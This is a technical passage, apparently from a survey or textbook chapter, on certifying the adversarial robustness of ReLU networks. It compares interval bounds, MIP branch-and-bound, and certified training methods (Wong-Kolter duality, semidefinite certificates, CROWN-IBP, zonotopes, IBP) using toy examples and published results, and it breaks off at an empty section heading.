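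The ReLU can then narrow the interval. It leaves a stably active neuron's interval unchanged, reduces a stably inactive neuron's interval to zero, and keeps only the part of an unstable neuron's interval above zero.

Suppose ε = 0.1, so each pixel's interval has a width of 0.2, and the absolute weights of every neuron add up to 3. The inputs to the first layer's ReLUs then have a width of 0.6. If all the neurons are stably active, each further layer triples the width, which reaches 48.6 at the fifth layer. If every interval is centred on zero instead, each ReLU halves the width, so the multiplier is 1.5 and the width at the fifth layer is about 3. Halving all the weights in this second case lowers the multiplier to 0.75, so widths shrink with depth, to about 0.1 at the fifth layer.

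Smaller weights narrow the intervals but do not always make the proof easier. In a five-layer network without biases, halving every weight divides both the margins and the output interval widths by 32, so the proof is just as hard. The proof gets easier when the intervals narrow and the margins stay the same. This is possible because interval widths include weights whose effects cancel in the real network. For two layers with no ReLU switching in between, the output depends on the product $W_2 W_1$, in which positive and negative terms can offset each other, while the interval width depends on $|W_2||W_1|$, whose terms are all nonnegative and so cannot cancel.

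Width also limits how loose the triangle relaxation can be. For a given width $D$, the triangle's height $-lu/(u-l)$ is at most $D/4$, which it reaches when the interval is centred on zero. The triangle is much flatter if an interval of the same width barely crosses zero.

### Two variants of the two-neuron network

The two-neuron network needed five nodes in the branch-and-bound run in the previous section. Two small changes each make the network easy for the solver, for different reasons. Both variants keep $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $[-1, 1]$ and have the same true minimum margin of 0.5.

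The *stable variant* adds 2 to both biases and adjusts the constant in the margin:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 + 2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2 + 2, \qquad m = 6.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

Both ReLU inputs now lie in $[0, 4]$, so both ReLUs are stably active and the encoding needs no binary variables. The margin is $2.5 - 2x_1$, and one linear program finds its minimum. The interval bound is still $6.5 - 4 - 4 = -1.5$, as for the original network. The biases shifted the intervals without narrowing them, and interval arithmetic still combines $z_1 = 4$ with $z_2 = 4$, which no single input can produce.

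In the *aligned variant*, both neurons receive the same signal:

$$z_1 = z_2 = x_1, \qquad m = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

Both ReLU inputs lie in $[-1, 1]$, so both ReLUs are unstable. The interval bound, $2.5 - 1 - 1 = 0.5$, is exact, and so is the LP bound. The upper edges of the triangles give $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 1 \le 2$. The relaxation reaches this limit at $x_1 = 1$, where both 0-or-1 variables equal 1, so the solver never branches. The triangles are loose at $z = 0$, but the lowest margin occurs at a corner of both triangles, where the relaxation has no error.

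| | Original | Stable variant | Aligned variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable ReLUs | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Width of each neuron's input | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Sign patterns that occur | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Interval bound on the margin | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| LP bound on the margin | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nodes | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A network that is easy to solve by MIP is therefore not always easy to certify with intervals. An exact solver finishes at once on the stable variant, but certified training with intervals would penalise it as heavily as the original network. Conversely, if intervals can certify an image, MIP needs no branching, because the LP relaxation includes every neuron's interval as a constraint, so its bound is never worse than the interval bound.

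In practice the two properties often occur together, because narrower intervals raise the interval bound and also make a neuron's interval less likely to straddle zero. But training could strengthen one without the other.

### Separating the causes on larger networks

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, propose a "difficulty profile" that measures several of these properties separately:

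- the smallest margin found by sampling points in the ball;
- the distance from that margin down to the interval bound, divided by the size of the margin;
- the fraction of unstable neurons;
- the number of distinct local slopes among the sampled points, on a logarithmic scale;
- the effective number of input coordinates to which the margin is sensitive.

When calculated with the exact minimum instead of a sampled one, the relative interval gap is 4 for the original two-neuron network, 4 for the stable variant and 0 for the aligned one. Their unstable fractions are 1, 0 and 1, respectively. Only the original network needs a search, and identifying it takes both measures.

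The same separation appears at scale. Troxell and colleagues ran five specialised verifiers, with a limit of 600 seconds, on 225 instances they had built so that robustness could be established mathematically. In one family, the first layers map the entire ball to a single point, so the output of every later layer is constant. Four of the verifiers proved all five of these instances in under six seconds on average, even though the later layers can be arbitrarily large. The fifth could not read the networks. Another family had almost no variation in local slope among the sampled points, but verifiers still slowed down or timed out as the interval gap grew. Across all the benchmarks, the unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the margin was sensitive to only a few input coordinates.

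The choice of verifier also mattered. A third family pairs unstable neurons so that at least one of each pair is always active, a constraint that is missed when a verifier bounds each neuron separately. PyRAT proved all 14 of these instances, in 21 seconds on average, while Marabou proved only two. None of the five tools is a general MIP solver, so the results are better evidence for the distinction between the causes than for how long MIP would take.

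### Small margins and remaining classes

How much a relaxation gap matters depends on the true minimum margin. If the margin is 5, a bound that is too low by 4 still completes the proof, but if the margin is 0.01, almost any gap forces the solver to branch.

Troxell and colleagues tested networks with polynomial activations instead of ReLUs, placing the ball at a chosen distance from a known point on the decision boundary and giving α,β-CROWN 300 seconds per instance. It proved all five instances at a distance of 0.005, four at 0.001, and only one at 0.0001. The proofs that finished took between six and eight seconds on average at every distance, so the harder instances timed out rather than gradually taking longer. With ReLU networks and a ball only 0.1% smaller than the exact robust radius, several verifiers reported counterexamples that do not exist. Troxell and colleagues attribute these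 errors mainly to numerical tolerances.

Inputs that are only just non-robust are also difficult to verify. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD, the standard attack, almost always succeeds when the nearest adversarial example is close to the image, but fails much more often when that example is near the edge of the ball. When PGD fails, the exact solver has to search for the counterexample itself.

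The number of classes left to rule out has a less clear effect. Tjeng and colleagues report that mean verification time falls as the bounds eliminate more classes. The bounds eliminated an average of 3.14 of the ten classes on the adversarially trained digit classifier, less than half as many as on its certified counterpart. On a third network, trained with a semidefinite relaxation, the bounds eliminated none, and the mean time was 312 seconds.

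This is only a correlation, since the same bounds that fail to eliminate a class also leave ReLUs unstable. Their results from verifying four certified networks, which share one architecture but were each trained for a different ε, weaken it. From ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.4, the number of eliminated classes fell from 6.57 to 2.67 and the mean number of nodes rose from 1.91 to 57.32, but the total time rose only from 3.52 to 5.07 seconds. Presumably the total time grew much less than the search because it also includes the time spent computing bounds.

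### Dense and sparse weights

Tjeng and colleagues also tested the effect of weight density, using the 500-neuron network trained with the semidefinite relaxation. After training, they set the smallest weights to zero and scaled up the rest to keep the sum of absolute weights in each layer the same. Removing 80% of the hidden layer's weights and 25% of the output layer's reduced the mean verification time from 312.4 to 69.7 seconds and the share of timeouts from 16.45% to 3.23%, while the test error rose from 4.18% to 4.22%. Removing 90% of the hidden weights reduced the mean time to 22.2 seconds but raised the test error to 4.93%.

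Narrower intervals are unlikely to explain the speed-up, because the width recursion gives about the same total width across the hidden layer when the sum of absolute weights is unchanged. Tjeng and colleagues expected sparsity to help by making the MIP smaller and avoiding numerical problems from very small coefficients, but they did not test the two effects separately. The pruned networks were also somewhat less robust, with counterexamples for at least 17.97% of images at the highest sparsity, compared with 14.36% before pruning, so the solve times before and after pruning are not for equivalent problems.

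No theorem guarantees that sparse or small weights make verification easy. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) translates 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer, whose neurons each have at most three inputs and whose coefficients all lie between −1 and 1. The hardness also does not depend on a vanishing margin. For a formula with $m$ clauses, the network's maximum output is $m/3$ if the formula has a solution, and in every instance in the proof the maximum is at least $m/60$ from the threshold the verifier checks.

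The hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights either. Soltanalian adds a little random noise to every coefficient and proves that the right answer almost always stays the same. So no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every such network, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. The theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) likewise finds that sparse, small weights do not remove the worst case, even with one hidden layer, and suggests that training methods might guarantee efficient verification instead.

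### Weight penalties and dropout in 1,080 small networks

Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, measured widths, stable neurons and solve times together. They trained 1,080 networks to imitate three standard optimisation test functions of two variables. The networks had one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons, and used either ordinary ReLUs or clipped ReLUs, which cap the output at 2 or 5. The training loss included an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of absolute weights, with λ between 0 and 0.001. Gurobi then searched for each network's lowest output, with a limit of 300 seconds.

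For one of the functions, Plate and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. They expected these networks to be harder to optimise because dropout makes them store the same information redundantly.

They also counted each network's linear regions, the parts of the input domain on which the network is a single affine function. Each region corresponds to a pattern of active and inactive neurons that some input produces, so the count shows how many of the $2^U$ conceivable cases actually occur.

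The table compares each method with otherwise similar networks or encodings that do not use it. Ratios below 1 are reductions. The time ratios include only problems that Gurobi solved both with and without the method, which leaves out the hardest ones.

| Method | Interval width | Stable neurons (percentage points) | Linear regions | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.0000001 | 0.261 | +21.3 | 0.996 | 0.280 |
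| L1 penalty, λ = 0.00001 | 0.052 | +12.2 | 0.817 | 0.109 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.001 | 0.009 | +37.9 | 0.283 | 0.028 |
| Dropout, 10% | 12.761 | −20.4 | 4.098 | 5.825 |
| Dropout, 20% | 15.403 | −21.0 | 3.513 | 4.845 |
| Bounds from linear programs | 0.541 | +5.5 | 1.0 | 0.570 |
| Rescaled weights | 0.388 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.936 |
| ReLU clipped at 2 | 0.415 | +2.9 | 1.094 | 0.931 |

The weight penalty had by far the largest benefit. With λ = 0.001, Gurobi solved 349 of 360 problems, compared with 151 without a penalty. The weakest penalty cut the solve time by 72% without changing the number of linear regions, so a network can become much faster to optimise without becoming a simpler function. Raising λ from 0.0000001 to 0.00001 cut the time further even though the gain in stable neurons shrank, which suggests that the narrower bounds accounted for much of the speedup. Strong penalties made the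 networks less accurate, especially on the most irregular of the three functions.

Dropout made the networks harder to verify. They had three to four times more linear regions, a share of stable neurons about 20 percentage points lower and much wider intervals, and solving took roughly five to six times as long. At a dropout rate of 10%, Gurobi solved 146 problems, compared with 217 for the matching networks without dropout.

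The rescaling experiment confirms that narrow intervals alone are not enough to make verification fast. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. Plate and colleagues chose these numbers to minimise the sum of absolute weights and biases, which reduced interval widths by 61% but verification time by only 6%. This small speedup is expected from the encoding, because if $l$, $u$, $z$ and $h$ all shrink by the same factor, the triangle keeps its shape, the next layer undoes the change, and the LP bound on the output stays the same. Computing the bounds with linear programs, by contrast, tightens them relative to the values the neuron actually takes. This reduced the time by 43%, although the widths fell by less than with rescaling. Clipping also narrowed the intervals, but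 a clipped ReLU needs a second binary variable, which offset most of the gain.

In a ten-layer network, the big-M constants from interval arithmetic grew exponentially from layer to layer, as the width recursion predicts. Linear programs made the last layer's constants about 100 times smaller, but the growth was still exponential. Gurobi could not solve any of the unpenalised networks that had 50 neurons per layer and more than four hidden layers.

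Plate and colleagues optimised over a whole input domain rather than an ε-ball, so these effects may differ in size in robustness verification. In one of their domains, both inputs range from −2 to 2, and a network that approximates a curved function over such a domain needs many neurons that switch within it. A classifier can keep most of its ReLUs stable within each small ball even if they switch between one image and another. Tjeng and colleagues think that robust training encourages this stability within each ball, and they found that fewer ReLUs were provably stable in larger balls.

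The number of inputs differs as well. Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, cite an upper bound on the number of linear regions that grows like $W^{L n_0}$, for $L$ hidden layers of width $W$ and $n_0$ inputs. With ten hidden layers, the exponent is 20 for two inputs and 7,840 for a digit image with 784 pixels. The width recursion and the encoding are the same in both settings, so weight penalties should help and dropout should hurt for image classifiers too. But a factor of five measured on two inputs is weak evidence of the factor for an image classifier.

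## Training against linear and semidefinite relaxations

Certified training puts a verifier's bound into the loss, whereas weight penalties make a network easier to verify as a side effect. Two groups developed the first certified training methods at about the same time. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used linear programming. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, used semidefinite programming, which optimises over matrices. Few people now train networks with either method, but the two methods produced the certified digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues verified.

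### Wong and Kolter's dual bound

The minimum of the LP relaxation could serve as the margin bound in the loss, but this would require solving a linear program for each image and wrong class at every training step. Wong and Kolter avoid this with duality. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem whose feasible points all give lower bounds on the original minimum. Any one feasible point therefore gives a valid lower bound on the margin, and a single backward pass through the network produces such a point.

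Write the network as $z_{i+1} = W_i h_i + b_i$ and $h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)$, with $h_1 = x$, and let the last output $z_k$ be the margin against one wrong class. The pass starts with $\nu_k = -1$ and works down through the layers:

$$\hat\nu_i = W_i^\top \nu_{i+1}, \qquad \nu_{i,j} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if ReLU } j \text{ is always inactive} \\ \hat\nu_{i,j} & \text{if it is always active} \\ \frac{u_{i,j}}{u_{i,j}-l_{i,j}}\,\hat\nu_{i,j} & \text{if it is unstable.} \end{cases}$$

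The margin anywhere in the ball is then at least

$$J = -\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \nu_{i+1}^\top b_i \;-\; x^\top \hat\nu_1 \;-\; \epsilon\,\|\hat\nu_1\|_1 \;+\; \sum_{\text{unstable } (i,j)} l_{i,j}\max(\nu_{i,j}, 0).$$

The first two terms give the margin at $x$ when a line of slope $u/(u-l)$ replaces each unstable ReLU. The third subtracts the most that a perturbation can change this linear function. It contains the $\ell_1$ norm of $\hat\nu_1$, which is dual to the $\ell_\infty$ norm that bounds the perturbation. The fourth accounts for the error introduced by the relaxation. For each unstable ReLU with a positive coefficient $\hat\nu_{i,j}$, meaning that a larger output would lower the margin, it subtracts the coefficient times the height of the ReLU's triangle, $-lu/(u-l)$.

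In the two-neuron network, each hidden neuron has $\hat\nu = 1$ and $\nu = 0.5$, and the pass gives $\hat\nu_1 = (1, 0)$ at the input. The bound is $2.5 - 1 - 2 = -0.5$, which equals the minimum of the LP relaxation.

The formula needs $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron. Wong and Kolter compute them with the same formula, treating each neuron as if it were the output and moving up one layer at a time. The resulting bounds can be far tighter than those from interval arithmetic. In a randomly initialised network with four hidden layers, one output ranged from 1.81 to 1.85 over the ball. The dual bounds stayed close to that range, while interval arithmetic gave −11.68 to 13.47. These intermediate bounds are also the slowest part to compute, because they take a separate pass for every input coordinate and every unstable ReLU.

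One training step then consists of the following:

1. Compute $l$ and $u$ for each image in the batch, layer by layer.
2. Run the backward pass for every wrong class to get a lower bound on each margin.
3. Put these bounds into the cross-entropy loss.
4. Differentiate the result with respect to the weights, including their effect on $l$ and $u$, and update the weights.

From some random starting weights, training at ε = 0.1 got stuck. Wong and Kolter therefore started at ε = 0.05 and raised it gradually over the first half of training.

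Their digit classifier has two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 neurons. At ε = 0.1, it reached 94.18% certified accuracy, 95.89% empirical accuracy under PGD, and 98.20% standard accuracy. An ordinarily trained network with the same layers had 98.93% standard accuracy, but the dual bound could not certify it on any test image. Training took about five hours on one GPU, two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training.

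In the trained network, only a small share of the ReLUs in each layer were unstable, and about 90% of the ReLUs in the last hidden layer were always inactive. The convolutional filters were very sparse, with some entirely zero, which Wong and Kolter attribute to the norm in the third term. When they solved the linear programs exactly, they found that the dual bound was extremely tight on this network and much looser on random and ordinarily trained ones.

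### The semidefinite certificate

Raghunathan and colleagues bound how fast the margin can change. Along a straight line from $x$ to any point in the ball, the margin falls by at most ε times the largest value of $\|\nabla m\|_1$ on the way. For a network with one hidden layer, $m(x) = v^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx) + \text{constant}$, the gradient is $W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$, where $s_j$ is the slope of ReLU $j$, either 0 or 1. The first relaxation lets every slope take any value in $[0,1]$, whether or not some input produces that combination:

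$$m(x') \;\ge\; m(x) - \epsilon \max_{s \in [0,1]^n,\; t \in [-1,1]^d} t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s.$$

The only purpose of the vector $t$ is to write the sum of absolute values as a maximum. This quadratic problem is still hard and closely resembles the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph in two to cut as many edges as possible.

The second relaxation is semidefinite. Rescaling $s$ to $[-1,1]$ and stacking 1, $t$ and $s$ into one vector $y$ turns the quantity to maximise into $\tfrac14 y^\top M y$, where the matrix $M$ depends only on the weights. This equals $\tfrac14\langle M, yy^\top\rangle$, where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. Raghunathan and colleagues allow any matrix $P$ in place of $yy^\top$, provided it has no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1. The resulting problem is convex, so a solver can find its maximum.

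Solving it at every training step would again be too slow, and again a dual bound helps. For any vector $c$,

$$\langle M, P\rangle \;\le\; D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\big(M - \mathrm{diag}(c)\big) + \sum_i \max(c_i, 0),$$

where $D$ is the length of $y$ and $\lambda^+_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative. (To see this, split $M$ into $M - \mathrm{diag}(c)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(c)$, and use the fact that the diagonal of $P$ adds up to at most $D$.) The right-hand side is the dual certificate. Training adds it to the classification loss for each pair of classes and adjusts $c$ along with the weights, so a valid certificate is available at any point in training. The main cost is one leading eigenvector per pair. Ten classes make 45 pairs, of which each step uses a random nine.

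Unlike Wong and Kolter's bound, the certificate does not depend on the image, so once it has been computed for a pair of classes, certifying another image takes one ordinary forward pass. On images of digits at ε = 0.1, a network with 500 hidden neurons reached 95.8% standard accuracy and 65% certified accuracy.

The limit to one hidden layer comes from the gradient. With one hidden layer, the gradient is linear in the slopes, so multiplying it by $t$ gives a quadratic expression. A second hidden layer would multiply the slopes of two layers together, so the expression would no longer be quadratic. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, later relaxed the ReLU itself, which works at any depth, and obtained useful guarantees on three networks not trained for this relaxation. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness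 of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, proved that this newer certificate is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions and explained why it is usually conservative for several.

### CROWN-IBP and the cost of a step

CROWN, the backward bound propagation that GPU verifiers use, closely resembles Wong and Kolter's pass. The main difference is the line below each unstable ReLU. Wong and Kolter always use the slope $u/(u-l)$, whereas CROWN uses 1 if $u > |l|$ and 0 otherwise, which keeps the relaxation error small. Both methods run a backward pass for every hidden neuron to get its bounds $l$ and $u$. In a network with $L$ layers of $n$ neurons, this takes roughly $Ln$ times as long as an ordinary forward pass.

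*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which avoids most of this computation. The method takes the bounds on hidden neurons from interval arithmetic and runs the backward pass only for the final margins, so it needs about as many passes as there are classes, $n_L$. The table gives total training times for the fastest and slowest of five digit-recognition networks, each trained on one graphics processor. The last row is for a later version of Wong and Kolter's method, which uses random projections to save time.

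| Bound in the loss | Cost in forward passes | Fastest network (s) | Slowest network (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | about 2 | 245 | 1,032 |
| CROWN-IBP | about $n_L$ | 371 | 3,649 |
| Wong and Kolter's | about $Ln$ without projections | 1,708 | 160,794 |

The CROWN-IBP loss uses a weighted average of two lower bounds on each margin, $(1-\beta)\,\underline m_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$, which is also a valid lower bound. In most experiments, β fell from 1 to 0 while ε rose, so the linear relaxation stabilised early training, when interval bounds are very loose, and training finished with interval bounds alone. On MNIST digits at ε = 0.3, the best certified accuracy rose from 91.53% with intervals to 92.98%. The exception was CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) at ε = 2/255, where β stayed at 1 and the gain was larger, from 44.81% to 53.97%.

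Zhang and colleagues dropped the linear relaxation at larger ε because it seemed to restrict the network too much. With the version of Wong and Kolter's method in the table, the weights of one layer stopped growing during training and began to shrink at about ε = 0.2, while certified accuracy fell. At small ε such shrinkage may be useful. One CROWN-IBP network at ε = 0.1 certified nearly every training image but only 94.37% of test images, and a small L1 penalty raised the latter figure to 96.40%. (The next section takes up why looser bounds can train better.)

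### Why a certificate fits the network trained for it

Raghunathan and colleagues obtained a network that had the same layers as their own but was trained by Wong and Kolter's method. They applied both certificates to both networks at ε = 0.1.

| Training method | Empirical accuracy (PGD) | Certified by the semidefinite bound | Certified by the LP-based bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 85% | 65% | 1% |
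| LP-based | 78% | 7% | 74% |

Each certificate is nearly useless on the other network, although both networks resist the attack reasonably well. A possible explanation comes from the two-neuron network and its stable and aligned variants, which all have a true minimum margin of 0.5.

| | Original | Stable variant | Aligned variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
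| Semidefinite bound | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| MIP nodes | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Unlike Wong and Kolter's bound, the semidefinite bound proves the original network robust. But it does not benefit from the stable variant, because it allows every slope between 0 and 1 even for a ReLU that never switches. If the constant in the stable variant's margin were 6.3 instead of 6.5, the true minimum would be 0.3. Wong and Kolter's bound would still equal that minimum, but the semidefinite bound would drop to −0.11, too low to prove robustness. Training against either bound pushes the network to reduce whatever makes that bound loose, which is different for each.

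A bound that is usually tighter can certify fewer images on a network trained with a looser one. Zhang and colleagues trained a digit classifier with interval bounds for ε = 0.3. Interval bounds certified 89.32% of test images, CROWN 34.74%, and a version of Wong and Kolter's method 2.23%. For another network, trained at ε = 0.1, the figures were much closer, at 94.17%, 92.95% and 91.10% respectively.

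A single neuron reproduces the effect. Let $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.1$ with $x$ between −1 and 1. Interval bounds give the exact minimum, 0.1, because ReLU is never negative. Wong and Kolter's fixed slope uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge 0.5x$ and gives −0.4. CROWN uses slope 0 here, which also gives 0.1, but for $x$ between −1 and 1.5 it uses slope 1 and gives −0.9. A full LP relaxation keeps both lower edges of the triangle and gives 0.1 in either case. The failure therefore comes from picking one line in advance, which a MIP solver avoids by starting from the full relaxation.

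### Zonotopes and multi-neuron relaxations

More recent work has looked for bounds that are tighter than intervals and still cheap enough for training. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, use zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points $c + G\beta$, where each entry of β ranges over $[-1,1]$, so two neurons that depend on the same input share an entry of β and their uncertainties can cancel. Affine layers are exact. An unstable ReLU scales its input by $u/(u-l)$ and adds a new column to $G$ for the error, which amounts to the same relaxation as Wong and Kolter's. For the two-neuron network the result is

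$$m = 1.5 - \beta_1 - 0.5\,\beta_3 - 0.5\,\beta_4,$$

in which $x_2$, represented by $\beta_2$, has dropped out. The lower bound is again −0.5.

The loss is what differs. Earlier methods reduce the output set to its worst point, whereas set-based training penalises the size of the whole set:

$$(1-\tau)\,L(c) + \frac{\tau}{\epsilon}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^2},$$

where $c$ and $G$ now describe the network's $n$ outputs and τ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. This is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but a small output set around a correct centre leaves little room for a wrong answer. The cost over ordinary training is a factor equal to the number of columns in $G$, up to one for each input and each neuron.

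Set-based training outperformed interval training on some datasets but not others. Koller and colleagues certified each image with one zonotope pass and no branching. On digits at ε = 0.1, set-based training reached a certified accuracy of 95.89% and a standard accuracy of 98.76%, compared with 95.58% and 97.76% for interval training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, its certified accuracy was only slightly higher (37.79% against 36.83%), but its standard accuracy was much higher (63.87% against 46.54%). Interval training certified more on street-view house numbers, 46.93% against 39.60%, and set-based training certified almost nothing on the 200-class TinyImageNet. The comparison may favour set-based training, since interval-trained networks can score worse under a verifier other than the one used in their training.

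The size penalty may matter less than one would expect from the method's name. In an ablation on digits, a network trained without it (τ = 0) still had a certified accuracy of 89.40%, compared with 94.03% for the best setting. The centre $c$ shifts with the relaxation error of each unstable ReLU, so a loss on the centre probably already discourages large errors. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the approach to control, training and verifying a network at the same time.

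All these bounds treat each ReLU separately, which limits what they can certify exactly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give the example of a network that computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The output never exceeds 1, but the triangle relaxation allows 1.5. Earlier work they cite proved that no single-neuron relaxation gives exact bounds for any ReLU network computing this function. Training against such a relaxation therefore either leaves some looseness in the bounds or steers the network away from such functions.

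A multi-neuron relaxation constrains several neurons jointly. In this example it adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2$, which gives the exact maximum. Mao and colleagues prove that every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by a network that a strong enough multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. They also prove that the relaxation's error can be arbitrarily large on other networks, so it cannot replace branching. They suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations may work better than current methods, but leave the algorithm to future work. Balauca and colleagues (2025) smooth the loss with Gaussian noise to make training with tight relaxations possible.

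### What a MIP solver should gain

The prediction is clearest for Wong and Kolter's method. Their bound cannot exceed the minimum of the LP relaxation with the same $l$ and $u$. A MIP solver whose bounds on the hidden neurons are at least as tight will therefore settle, without branching, every image that the method certifies. On their digit classifier, only 1.71% of test images were neither certified nor vulnerable to the PGD attack, so at most that share would need a search. The loss also favours few unstable ReLUs, flat triangles and sparse weights, all of which should shorten the remaining searches and the computation of bounds. The certified classifier in Tjeng and colleagues' ablation, which had few unstable ReLUs, fits this prediction. The same reasoning applies to images that a zonotope pass certifies, although Koller and colleagues did not time an exact solver.

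Semidefinite training does not support that conclusion. Its certificate covers the original two-neuron network, on which the solver still needs five nodes, and its loss does not reward ReLU stability. As expected, Tjeng and colleagues measured slow verification on a semidefinite-trained network, though a single densely connected network is weak evidence.

Interval bounds matter most for CROWN-IBP because training usually ends with them. Interval bound propagation also underlies most certified training, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) note in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*.

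## Training with interval bounds

CROWN-IBP usually finishes training on interval bounds alone. Gowal and colleagues had shown in 2018 that a network can train on these bounds from start to finish, even though they are far too loose to certify an ordinary network. This works because training changes the weights until the bounds are tight enough. Their plots for a two-input toy example show the network's exact set of outputs over one ball of inputs and the corresponding interval box, which tightened visibly over the first 800 training steps.

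### The training step and its schedules

For each image $x$ with correct class $y$, interval bound propagation (IBP) training does the following:

1. Set the centre to $\mu = x$ and the half-width to $r = \epsilon$ in every coordinate.
2. At each affine layer, compute $\mu' = W\mu + b$ and $r' = |W|r$. At each ReLU, apply the ReLU to both ends of the interval, $\mu - r$ and $\mu + r$, and convert the result back to a centre and a half-width.
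3. At the last layer, compute a lower bound $\underline m_i$ on the margin against every wrong class.
4. Mix the ordinary loss with the loss at these worst-case margins:

$$\kappa\, L(m(x)) + (1-\kappa)\, L(\underline m).$$

5. Differentiate the whole calculation, including the absolute values in $|W|r$, and update the weights.

In step 3, Gowal and colleagues subtract the two classes' rows of the last weight matrix and bound the difference in scores directly. Bounding each score separately and then subtracting would be less precise. Suppose the last hidden neuron's output $h$ lies in $[0, 2]$, the correct class scores $h$ and a wrong class scores $0.5h$. Separate bounds allow a margin as low as $0 - 1 = -1$, although the true margin, $0.5h$, is never negative. At ε = 0.4, bounding the difference directly raised the median certified accuracy of a small digit classifier from 74.33% to 75.06%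 and made almost no difference to a large one.

Each training step also takes less time than in adversarial training. On a small digit classifier, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with interval bounds, 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven attack steps.

Both ε and κ change gradually during training. For digits, Gowal and colleagues trained for 60,000 steps, starting with 2,000 steps of ordinary training (ε = 0 and κ = 1). Over the next 10,000 steps, ε rose linearly to its target while κ fell to 0.5 or 0, whichever gave the better network. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 100,000 steps, with 5,000 in the first phase and 50,000 in the second. Without the gradual rise in ε, none of their digit classifiers exceeded 11.35% accuracy at ε = 0.4, which is about the accuracy of giving every image the same label.

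The target can also exceed the ε used for testing. The best digit classifier at ε = 0.1 came from training at 0.2, and the best at ε = 0.3 from training at 0.4.

### One evaluation on the two-neuron network

The two-neuron network has the margin $m = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with both inputs in $[-1, 1]$. The interval lower bound on this margin is −1.5.

At the unperturbed input, the margin is 2.5 and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-2.5}) \approx 0.079$. At the interval bound, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{1.5}) \approx 1.701$. With κ = 0.5, the training loss is 0.890, and nearly all of it comes from the interval-bound term.

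To see which changes lower the second number, let the first-layer weights $w_{jk}$ and biases $b_j$ vary. As long as both neurons can be active somewhere in the ball,

$$\underline m = 2.5 - \sum_{j=1}^{2} \big(|w_{j1}| + |w_{j2}| + b_j\big).$$

Shrinking any weight raises the bound, whatever the weight's sign, and so does lowering either bias. (Raising the constant or shrinking the output weights would help as well.)

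| Change | Interval bound | Interval loss | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1.5 | 1.701 | 0.5 |
| halve all four first-layer weights | 0.5 | 0.474 | 1.5 |
| set both weights on $x_2$ to zero | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.5 |
| set both weights on $x_1$ to zero | 0.5 | 0.474 | 1.5 |
| lower both biases to −2 | 2.5 | 0.079 | 2.5 |

In this network, the interval loss acts like an L1 penalty whose strength depends on the image. One unit of absolute weight adds about 0.82 to the loss when the bound is −1.5 but only about 0.02 when it is 4, so the penalty becomes weak once the bound proves an image robust by a wide margin. The penalty applies equally to the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$, although removing the $x_1$ weights improves the true minimum and removing the $x_2$ weights does not change it.

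The last row has the lowest loss because both neurons are off. The margin is then 2.5 everywhere in the ball, and the proof is trivial. In real training, the network needs those neurons to classify other images, which limits how far the biases can fall, but the loss still pushes them down.

### Why early training is unstable

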